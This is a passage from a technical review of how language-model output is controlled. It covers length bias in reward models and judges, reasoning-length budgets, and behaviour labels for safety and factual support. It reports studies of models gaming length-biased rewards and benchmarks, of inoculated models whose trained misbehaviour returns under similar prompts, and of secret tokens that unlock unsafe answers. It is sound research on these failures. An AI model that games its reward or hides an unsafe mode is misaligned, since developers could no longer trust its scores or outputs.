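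The two models in the reading test show why SARI should be paired with a metric that measures meaning. When the target changed from grade 7 to grade 5, BERTScore fell from 0.946 to 0.939 for one model and from 0.939 to 0.929 for the other. Agrawal and Carpuat treat differences above 0.005 as significant, so a developer who watched both metrics would have been warned. The warning may have been a false alarm for the second model, whose readers answered just as many questions. BERTScore also ranked the nine systems poorly, so it is more useful for detecting damage to meaning than for choosing the best system. Alva-Manchego and colleagues similarly recommend checking BERTScore first and looking at SARI only if the output passes.

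Recent papers often report measures of both simplicity and accuracy. *SimpCue* uses SARI as its main measure alongside BERTScore, but cautions that a valid simplification may differ from a single reference. Guidroz and colleagues refined their prompt over 824 rounds, scoring each version by its readability minus a penalty for lost, added or distorted claims. Language models did the scoring, so some prompts could have scored well because of the models' mistakes, but a later trial with readers showed a gain in comprehension.

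People can then compare the two or three settings that remain. Schwarzer and Kauchak found that rankings of their five versions became fairly stable with 50 to 60 sentences, and that adding sentences helped more than adding raters. Detecting small differences takes more data. With 50 ratings per system, *MUSS* had a margin of error of about 0.3 points on simplicity, and halving it would take about 200 ratings per system.

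## Length control in chat and reasoning models

A simplification system can raise its score by cutting text. A chat model can raise its score by writing more, because people and automatic judges tend to prefer longer answers. Developers use those preferences both to train chat models and to rank them, so here too a higher score may come from a change in length rather than better content.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, allow a cleaner test of length control. Developers can train them to produce reasoning of a requested length and then check whether the final answer is correct.

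### Longer answers after preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with pairs of answers and labels marking the better answer in each pair. Developers train a reward model to predict the labels by giving each answer a score, then train the chat model to write answers that score highly. A penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from its starting point.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the rise in reward remains when length is held fixed. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets: WebGPT (answers to general questions, compared by people), Stack (technical answers, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). They grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in buckets 20 tokens wide (a token here is a word or piece of a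 word). They averaged the reward gains within the buckets, weighting each bucket by its number of answers, and divided this average by the overall gain.

| Dataset | Tokens per answer, before and after | Reward gain | Share of the gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 27.2% |

Longer answers accounted for almost all of the gain on WebGPT and about half of the gain on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the lengths overlapped more, and the share of the gain that did not come from length was 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. The Stack model may have relied less on length because its answers were already close to the maximum.

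Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content and rewards only closeness to a target length L:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The next table shows how often language models acting as annotators preferred each system's answers to the starting model's. The last column is for a system that had no further training, wrote eight answers and returned the longest.

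| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118 tokens) | 48% (141 tokens) |
| Stack | 58% (257 tokens) | 59% (252 tokens) | 57% (249 tokens) |
| RLCD | 63% (94 tokens) | 64% (98 tokens) | 52% (117 tokens) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, which is strong evidence that these reward models added little. But length can't fully explain the wins, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-trained model's answer and still did worse. Training towards a length evidently changed the content too, just as ACCESS's length token led to simpler words. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

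They also tried to remove the bias at its source by balancing the preference data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where the resulting chat model wrote 148 tokens per answer, fewer than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with the standard version. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance at predicting preferences, with an accuracy of 52.6%. On RLCD, the reward model's scores remained almost as strongly correlated with length as before.

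### Correcting a leaderboard for length

AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed baseline model's answers. A language model judges each pair, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. At the time of the study below, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a developer could raise a model's AlpacaEval score. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

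Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The term θ is the model's quality relative to the baseline, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ is the weight of that difficulty for this model. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the judge's sensitivity to the length difference. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. After the regression is fitted, ΔL is set to zero and the predicted probabilities are averaged over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

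| Model | Original win rate, concise → detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |

For the first two models, the correction removed most or all of the benefit of asking for detail. For the other two, the gap fell from 14 or 15 points to about 12. Their concise answers may really have been worse, or the correction may have been incomplete.

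The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose standard answers were about half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places in the rankings. Several open models trained on preference data fell by eight. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

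The corrected score could also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where a full answer was clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to length, so the estimated win rate at equal length was 25.9%, compared with 3.7% on the original benchmark. Constraining the length term reduced the estimate to 12.2%.

A deeper difficulty is that a longer answer can be better because of what it adds. If it wins because it includes a necessary warning, an equal-length comparison may take away credit it deserves. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* addresses this by splitting the win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the length-dependent amount of information in the answer.

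### Length bias in newer judges and reward models

The models in both of those studies are long out of date, but the bias persists in newer ones. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that language-model judges gave higher scores to longer answers. Controlling for length hardly changed its estimates of how much judges favour their own answers, so length doesn't explain every bias in these judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a preference for length among the known faults of both judges and reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.37 in recent reward models, even where training was meant to remove the bias.

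A correlation alone doesn't prove bias, since the longer answer may be the better one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a measure that takes this into account:

$$\text{length bias} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{better answer longer}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{better answer shorter}}$$

A judge that picks the better answer 80% of the time when it is longer, but 60% of the time when it is shorter, has a length bias of 20 points. A judge that is equally accurate in both cases has a length bias of zero, no matter how often the longer answer is better.

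Correcting for length bias can help. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates the part of a reward that comes from length and subtracts it after training. This raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead add training pairs designed to separate content quality from wordiness.

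Correcting for length can also penalise useful detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which balancing the data, or predicting length separately from quality, lowered the reward model's overall accuracy. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, both methods more than doubled the failure rate. The paper also argues that correcting a single bias pushes the chat model to exploit others. Scoring against a written checklist still favours longer answers, because most criteria reward including something and a longer answer has more chances to include it.

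### Training a model to think for a requested length

In the preference experiments, the judge's bias toward longer responses affected the score. Using maths problems with known answers removes that source of error, because extra words raise the score only if they lead to the right answer.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 maths problems. They added an instruction to each problem, such as "Think for 1024 tokens". The number was random, between 100 and 4,000, and had nothing to do with the problem's difficulty. The reward for an output y was

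$$r(y) = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,\left|n_{\text{requested}} - n_y\right|$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n counts tokens. A correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too long or too short earns 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length earns nothing.

This training pushes the model to follow the length instruction far more strongly than most simplification data pushes a model to follow its control tokens, because the requested length varied widely and the model couldn't predict it from the problem.

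The reported mean error on maths was only 3%, but this is the difference between the average length and the target, so outputs that are too long and too short cancel out. They don't cancel in the root-mean-square error, shown in the table below.

| Type of problem | Error after the main training | Error after 500 more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 18.4% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 31.4% | 16.8% |
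| General knowledge | 42.6% | 33.5% |

Aggarwal and Welleck tested budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. By a rough calculation, a model that always wrote about 730 tokens, the best constant for those four budgets, would have an error of 57%. L1 therefore followed the requested length closely on maths but much more loosely on general knowledge, which this training didn't cover. Its largest errors on general knowledge came at the high budgets, where more reasoning was of little use.

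Accuracy rose with the token budget. The next table shows results on AIME, a hard US school maths competition. The 2025 problems came out after all the models had finished training. L1-Exact is the version described above, and L1-Max treats the requested number of tokens as a maximum. The last row shows the same base model, trained to reason within 4,000 tokens but without length requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
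|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact, 1,024 tokens | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| L1-Exact, longer reasoning | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| L1-Max, 1,024 tokens | 16.3% | 11.9% |
| L1-Max, longer reasoning | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| No length requests | 32.1% | 25.4% |

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers, and the last step is the square root of 104,976 + 186,624. With 512 tokens, the model miscalculated the sum as 391,600 and answered 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum, 291,600, checked the square root and answered 540. Across many outputs, words associated with checking and self-correction appeared about twice as often at 4,096 tokens as at 512.

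Training a model to meet a length also worked better than enforcing the length during generation. An earlier method, S1, cuts the reasoning off when the token budget runs out, or adds the word "Wait" if the model stops too soon. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1's.

Averaged over the maths tests, L1-Exact, which aims for an exact length, was about one point less accurate than the model without length requests. The extra training that made its lengths more precise also slightly lowered its accuracy at high budgets. An exact budget is set for the whole corpus, so an easy sum gets as many tokens as an Olympiad problem. L1-Max avoids this because its reward for a correct answer grows as the reasoning gets shorter. It matched the accuracy of the model without length requests, often with far fewer tokens than L1-Exact.

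### Effort levels in current models

Developers of current models mostly offer an effort level instead of a number of tokens. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a system prompt with a line that states the reasoning effort on a scale from 1 to 100. This line is a control token written in ordinary words, but DeepSeek trained the model to follow it by reward rather than by labelling reference texts.

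The reward includes a penalty for each reasoning token, and the penalty shrinks as the requested effort b rises:

$$k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b - b_{\min})/\tau}$$

Here k₀ is the penalty at the lowest effort used in training, and τ determines how fast the penalty falls as effort increases. DeepSeek compares outputs only with others at the same effort level, so a short answer at low effort doesn't compete with a long one at high effort.

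The exponential form has a simple motivation. Suppose that each further token helps less than the one before, so that after ℓ tokens the benefit of one more is a·e^(−ℓ/s). The model should stop when this benefit equals the penalty per token, k(b)/L, where L is a reference length. Solving for ℓ gives

$$\ell^{*}(b) = s\,\log\frac{aL}{k_0} + \frac{s}{\tau}\,(b - b_{\min})$$

so each extra point of effort should add about the same number of tokens to a given problem. The values of a and s depend on the problem, which lets the model think longer about hard ones without a separate system to predict the right length.

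| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| MathArena Apex (very hard maths) | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

These gains took roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. The gains can't come from matching the wording or length of a reference, because the tests check answers or whether code works. But they are very uneven. MathArena Apex, one of the eight reasoning benchmarks, accounts for more than half of their average gain, while scores on a set of graduate-level science questions rose by only 1.3 points. Effort levels between 60 and 80 gave most of the maximum accuracy for less than half of the tokens.

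The gains were also less regular when the model worked as a coding agent. DeepSeek tried three agent programs on two benchmarks. Higher effort always produced more tokens, but in most of the six combinations accuracy levelled off or dipped at some intermediate setting.

Anthropic's *Effort*, the developer guide for its Claude models, describes five effort levels, from low to max, and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Anthropic offers ordinary users the same choice in a menu. The guide warns that the max level on Claude Fable 5.2 often brings only a small gain over the level below. It also says that effort barely changes the length of that model's replies, so users who want a shorter reply have to ask for one.

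A named level also has no fixed meaning. Anthropic says the levels on Claude Sonnet 5.5 produce different amounts of thinking than on its predecessor, and recommends that developers test several on their own tasks. Such testing resembles the search over control token values and is open to the same objection if the test tasks don't resemble the real ones.

Other studies disagree about how strongly effort settings affect length. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models on six kinds of reasoning task. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost exactly as much at high effort as at low. The setting had more effect on harder tasks, but still much less than the choice of task. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit and that the models learned during training how much reasoning each problem needs. By contrast, *HireWatch*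 (2026), which tests compliance with US employment law, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's thinking grew from 908 characters at low effort to 2,954 at high effort. Some of the disagreement may come from the tasks, since simple arithmetic needs little reasoning at any setting.

### Asking for a length in ordinary words

Models without special training for length follow length instructions less closely. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested such instructions across tasks and languages and found models generally unreliable at following them. They did worst when asked for long texts, often stopping well short of their developers' advertised maximum length. But the small commercial models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, came within about 10% of the requested length, so the difficulty varies with the model and the task.

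Results also depend on the scoring rules. *LIFEBench* reports the share of outputs within an accepted distance of the target length and the average relative deviation from it. *LARFT* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to follow length instructions, uses the same measures but leaves out targets of 4,000 words or more, about a tenth of the test, because its base models can't write that much. *LARFT* also uses a benchmark for longer writing that penalises texts more for being too short than for being too long, so a model could improve its score by writing more whatever the request.

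Requests for a thinking length show the same weakness. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning on school maths problems to a given number of tokens. The model used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024, so quadrupling the requested length increased the actual length by only 70%. A test at a single budget between 256 and 1,024 tokens could have shown excellent compliance, because the model would have used about that many tokens anyway.

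### Separating length from its causes

Accuracy was the same at every budget in the Qwen3-8B experiment, but this is weak evidence about what would happen if the model really thought for four times as long. Hu and Wang make the same point about their own study. Researchers have to check that the length of the reasoning changed before they interpret constant accuracy. Constant accuracy doesn't prove that control failed, either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found no significant effect of effort on two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but a model can faithfully follow a request for longer reasoning on a task where more reasoning doesn't help.

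Comparing a model's naturally long and short outputs is also misleading because hard problems tend to cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so long reasoning can look harmful even where it helps. L1 avoids this because users can set any length budget for the same problem, just as they can attach any length token to the same source sentence.

The setting may also change more than length. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", notes that the effort levels of gpt-oss alter the system prompt as well as the amount of thinking. For its claims about the effect of thinking, it therefore relies on limits that change only the number of tokens. Since a limit can cut a thought off midway, it also takes eight unrestricted outputs for each question and compares the longer ones with the shorter ones. It plots every result against the length the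 model produced, not the length requested.

Applying this to control tokens would mean plotting SARI, or preferably readers' scores on comprehension questions, against the measured length ratio while holding the other tokens fixed.

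## Whether training on behaviour labels changes behaviour

Anyone can check whether a model followed a length token by counting characters. Developers care more about whether an answer is helpful, harmless or supported by evidence, which no simple count measures. They can still train on labels for these qualities. A scorer, usually another model, rates each training text, the rating becomes a label, and the model learns to write text that matches a given label. The model may then become more helpful or harmless, or it may only get better at producing text that the scorer rates highly.

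### From the scorer to the learned behaviour

The argument for doubt runs as follows:

1. The developer wants a property, such as harmlessness, but has only the labels that a scorer produces.
2. The model learns from the texts and their labels, and gets no other information about which texts have the property.
3. For a prompt x and a label c, a model that fits the labelled data perfectly will write the text y with probability

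$$P(y \mid x, c) = P(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(c \mid x, y)}{P(c \mid x)}$$

4. The term P(c | x, y) is the scorer's verdict on the text. The good label therefore makes a text more likely if the scorer would approve it, whatever the reason for the approval.

Suppose a scorer flags every sentence that contains a swear word. Of 1,000 training sentences, 100 are insults. Swear words appear in 80 of the insults and in 40 harmless sentences, so the scorer marks 880 sentences as good, including 20 insults. A model that learns the good label perfectly will write insults 2.3% of the time, down from 10%, but the scorer will overstate the improvement because it will flag none of the model's sentences. The model will also avoid harmless swearing, and the label will do little to reduce insults in business letters, where they are usually politely worded.

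The argument no longer holds when the scorer checks the property itself, which is nearly the case for a program that checks Python code against a style guide. Random mistakes also do little harm, because they contain no false pattern for the model to learn. If a scorer mislabels a random tenth of the same sentences, only 10 of the 820 marked as good (1.2%) are insults. Rare mistakes may not matter much either, because this kind of training imitates existing text. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, searches for whatever scores well, which is how chat models came to exploit reward models that favoured long answers.

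### Four tests

If labels really change behaviour, the change should appear on unfamiliar prompts and under measures that played no part in the labelling. A sceptic can reply that the model still contains the unwanted behaviour, that the label may have picked up surface features such as length, and that good results with the label reveal little about the model without it. Four tests help to separate these views:

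1. Measure the outputs with something other than the scorer that set the labels, such as human raters.
2. Compare outputs that match in length, wording or any other surface feature the scorer might have rewarded.
3. Use kinds of prompts that the labelled data didn't cover.
4. Remove the label, or replace it with its opposite.

Testing a model with the label reversed can provide evidence for both sides. If the model writes more toxic text when the label requests it, the label works, but the model can also still write toxic text.

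### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels from the start of training. Their models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. Automatic scorers rated each sentence for toxicity or personal information, or each line of Python code for style. The researchers put a "good" or "bad" token before each one, depending on whether its score passed a threshold.

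The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with the tokens. However, the same classifier labelled the training data and scored the samples, and the labeller was also the scorer for personal information and code style. This matters little for code style, because the scorer comes close to defining the property, but the toxicity classifier could have missed the same insults when labelling and when scoring.

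Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts meant to provoke bad outputs, over ten rounds. On toxicity and personal information, the labelled models' average scores stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary models', so the effect extended to hostile prompts. But the scores rose with each round and showed no clear sign of levelling off. The worst prompt for the labelled model drew out more personal information (0.058 detected items per character) than the worst prompt for the ordinary model (0.036).

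Korbak and colleagues started every sample from the labelled models with the good token and blocked the bad one. Their experiments don't show what the models would write with no token or with the bad token.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, extended the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a warning tag at 5% of the positions in unsafe passages, scattered throughout the text. During generation, a search method called SafeBeam checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next and drops the half of the candidate continuations where it is most likely. The developer doesn't put the tag in the prompt.

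The models were tested after further training on school maths, which tends to weaken safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
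| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Complete recipe, including tags | 8.4% |

Removing unsafe text made the model less safe, which supports labelling bad text instead of deleting it. The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% is the best available estimate of what the tags added, although SafeBeam may explain some of the drop. When Maini and colleagues added the tags only during instruction training, about 30% of requests succeeded. They conclude that the tags must be added early, but that model's pretraining also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, so timing isn't the only difference.

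Korbak and colleagues compared timing more cleanly. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in roughly the last tenth.

### Rated attributes in chat models

Chat models can learn from labels for several qualities at once. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, trained a model with 43 billion parameters in four steps:

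1. Train one model to predict human ratings of an answer for quality, helpfulness, humour, toxicity and three other attributes, each from 0 to 9.
2. Use it to rate a larger collection of conversations.
3. Train a second model to write each answer, given the prompt and the ratings.
4. Generate new answers with the quality rating set to 9, rate them with the first model, and train on them too.

When generating answers, Dong and colleagues set the quality and helpfulness labels to 9 and all other labels to 0. GPT-4 scored the answers to 80 prompts. A model trained on the same conversations without ratings got 79.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's score, while one trained with human ratings as labels got 96.2%. Some extra training on the best answers raised this to 98.1%, and replacing the human ratings with predicted ones raised it to 102.7%. Dong and colleagues attribute the last gain to the predictor smoothing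 out noise in the human ratings, which is consistent with random mistakes weakening a label without misdirecting it.

Twelve volunteers also preferred the final model to ChatGPT 3.5, with an estimated win rate of 59%, but the confidence intervals of the two models' ratings overlapped. The final model's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT. Dong and colleagues argue that GPT-4's bias toward long answers had only a slight effect, since the lead was nearly as large with human judges. But people also tend to prefer longer answers, so the quality label may partly measure length. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) released a dataset with separate ratings for several attributes, partly to make models less likely to learn that longer answers are better.

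The toxicity label gives better evidence because Dong and colleagues varied it and measured the result with Perspective, a separate classifier. On 100 prompts from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, the average toxicity score rose with each increase in the setting, from 0.063 at 0 to 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9, but the total increase was only about 0.04. Dong and colleagues recognise that malicious users could ask for toxic answers, and suggest limiting which attributes users can change.

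When asked for a joke with the humour label set to 6 or below, the model said it didn't know any, although it told one at 9. A teacher who set the label low to get a serious tone would, as a side effect, get a false statement about what the model can do.

Later work found that the labels control the model only loosely. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM doesn't explicitly enforce the requested ratings. Its revised method samples several answers and trains the model towards the probabilities that a rating model implies, much as in the formula above. This should make the model follow the labels more closely, but it also makes the model depend more on what the rating model detects. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and assigned very low probability to ordinary text.

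*MOSAIC* (2026) warns that a model may also learn to refuse harmless requests simply because a safety token is present. To prevent this, the method runs the same model on harmless requests without the token, then trains it to give the same answers when the token is present.

### Labels for factual support

Two earlier studies used labels to stop models from making things up. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) used WikiBio, a dataset that pairs tables of facts about people with the opening sentences of their Wikipedia biographies. About 62% of those sentences contain information that isn't in the table, so a model trained on them learns to invent details.

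Filippova scored each training sentence for unsupported content in two ways. One scorer counted words that don't appear in the table. The other compared a model given the table with one given only the preceding words of the sentence. It counted a word as unsupported if the first model failed to predict it and the second gave it a higher probability. Filippova sorted the scores into five levels, gave each level a tag, and generated text with the tag for the lowest level. People then rated 200 outputs from each model.

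| Model | Faithful sentences | Table facts covered | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 51% | 4.5 | 41.0 |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 4.3 | 36.5 |
| Tags from comparing models | 66% | 4.5 | 36.1 |

Human raters had no part in the labelling, so these gains pass the first test. BLEU fell because the references contain unsupported facts, and a model that omits such facts matches the references less closely. The tags improved the text by moving it away from the references, which is the opposite of calibration to a benchmark.

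Length could explain some of the gain, because a shorter sentence has less room for errors. Filippova responds that the difficulty lies in cutting false statements without losing information. The version with tags from comparing models covered as many facts as the version without tags, so it can't have improved just by leaving out facts from the table. But the comparison doesn't control for length, because dropping invented details also shortens a sentence.

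The two scorers also differed on what counts as unsupported. One training sentence describes a man as a Yugoslav footballer and manager, but his table has no entry for occupation. The word-overlap scorer gave the sentence a high score for unsupported content. The scorer that compares models gave it zero, because his clubs and his years as a manager imply the occupation. A model trained with the word-overlap scorer would learn to avoid reasonable inferences as well as inventions.

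*Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) applied similar tokens to conversations based on Wikipedia passages. In the training data, 44% of the replies used the first person, and a classifier judged that only 23% followed from the passage. One token recorded whether the reply used words such as "I", another recorded how many of its words came from the passage, and a third recorded whether the classifier judged that it followed from the passage.

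With the tokens set to their most faithful values, human ratings of faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64 out of 5, and ratings of objectivity from 2.82 to 4.53. Relevance fell slightly, from 4.84 to 4.66. When a user said they had no sense of balance, a related model replied with a fact about unicycles and mountain biking, which was faithful to its source but a poor answer.

On topics absent from the training data, the share of replies that a classifier judged to follow from the passage rose from 44.9% to 89.8%. The same classifier had supplied one of the control tokens, and Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that this gives their models an advantage on the automatic measures. The human raters saw only familiar topics, so they did not check this result. Even with all three tokens, a model told a user that George Foreman had invented the grill he promoted, while naming the real inventor in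 the same sentence.

Newer work still uses this kind of label. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) trains a model to write faithful answers under one token and unfaithful answers under another. When the model answers a question, the method compares its outputs under the two tokens and amplifies the difference. The method deliberately keeps the unwanted behaviour in the model as an example of what to avoid.

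### Labels in a separate channel

A model without labels has to infer from the preceding text what kind of text comes next. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's prediction of the next word as an average over the possible kinds of text, each weighted by how likely it seems so far. The prompt can shift those weights, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit, for example, may lead the model to write like Reddit. A label fixes the kind of text instead, provided that the prompt can't override it.

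Castillo and colleagues built a model with 3 billion parameters in which a separate encoder processes the labels. The part that generates text can use the encoder's output but can't change the encoder. The labels come from 844 groups of features found in the internal activity of another language model. Each stretch of training text, about 256 tokens long, has labels for features that are present and some that are absent. They also spliced documents together to make the earlier text less useful for predicting what follows, which makes the labels more useful.

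Castillo and colleagues tested their model on concepts from a steering benchmark, with a language model as judge. They then used prompts to try to remove the concept from the answers. Their model kept 92% of its concept score, compared with 73% for a similar-sized model fine-tuned with a SteerLM-style list of labels. Castillo and colleagues' model still kept 88% when it used a one-sentence description of a concept, through a mapping fitted on other concepts.

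Those two models differ in their pretraining, but Castillo and colleagues also report a smaller, better-controlled experiment. It compared a labelled model of 412 million parameters with an ordinary model of 399 million, trained on the same data with the same recipe. Under several kinds of opposing input, the labelled model scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for the concept, and the ordinary one scored at most 0.83. This is strong evidence that labels can change the content of text, as well as its length or reading grade. The concepts come from a general benchmark, though, so the result doesn't directly show control over honesty or harmlessness. Directly changing the model's internal activity also weakened the labels' effect about as much as it weakened other steering methods.

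Labels that already come with web pages have more modest effects. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that topic labels visibly changed a model's continuations, while format labels, such as "News Article" or "Personal Blog", had subtler effects. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reported up to 33% faster pretraining from putting web addresses before training documents. Suitable addresses in the prompt also reduced harmful outputs.

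### Behaviour without the label

A model trained with labels may rely on them too much. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with source labels were worse at working out the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt. The disadvantage disappeared with longer prompts. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* uses web addresses as labels and leaves them out in the last part of training so that the model can work without them.

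The best time to introduce safety tags in training depends on whether the model will use them when generating text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when the measures from *Safety Pretraining* began. Starting them midway through pretraining produced the safest model under ordinary generation, but starting them at the beginning produced the safest model under SafeBeam, which uses the tag. A developer who tested only with SafeBeam would therefore have chosen the wrong schedule for a model that runs without it.

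In inoculation prompting, the label is a training prompt that tells the model to show the unwanted behaviour in the data. The method depends on the developer removing this prompt when the model is in use, hoping that the behaviour will stay tied to it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that prompts which drew out more of the behaviour before training suppressed it better afterwards. One explanation is that such a prompt already accounts for the bad examples, so training changes the model less in general. Suitable prompts can be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to produce the behaviour they were meant to label, perhaps because the untrained model refused.

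The method suppresses the behaviour by default, but the model still learns it. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave far beyond coding. The inoculated models rarely misbehaved this way by default, but prompts similar to the training prompt brought the behaviour back. Prompts that only mentioned the training topic also brought it back to some degree, including one that asked for secure code.

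In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the training data taught GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, it did so in 31% of its answers on one test. With inoculation, restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. When a different training prompt was used, the behaviour returned only under very similar prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the trained behaviour returns more strongly when a new prompt produces internal activity closer to that produced by the training prompt. Similarity in wording was a weaker predictor.

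Developers have tried to contain the behaviour better by using an invented token instead of an ordinary sentence. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), three prompts without the token all increased misbehaviour, and prompts asking for the opposite of the token often increased it too. The model seems to have responded more to the token's presence than to its meaning in the sentence.

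*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) comes closest to a test with matched surface features. It compared a trained token with untrained ones and measured how much of their effects on the model's internal activity an arbitrary token in the same place reproduced. An arbitrary token typically reproduced 77% to 100% of the effect of a token copied from an ordinary word, but only 12% to 40% of the trained token's effect. So much of the copied token's effect came from having any one-token system prompt, while most of the trained token's effect was specific to that token.

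Another response is to remove the label's effect. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) restores the training prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without that prompt. By contrast, *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) trains one model to give safe, unsafe and refusing answers under different secret tokens. The model's safety depends on users never getting access to the unsafe setting.

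### Which experiments passed which test

| Experiment | Independent measure | Matched surface features | New kinds of input | Label removed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad tokens | Not tested | Not tested | Partly passed, on hostile prompts | Not tested |
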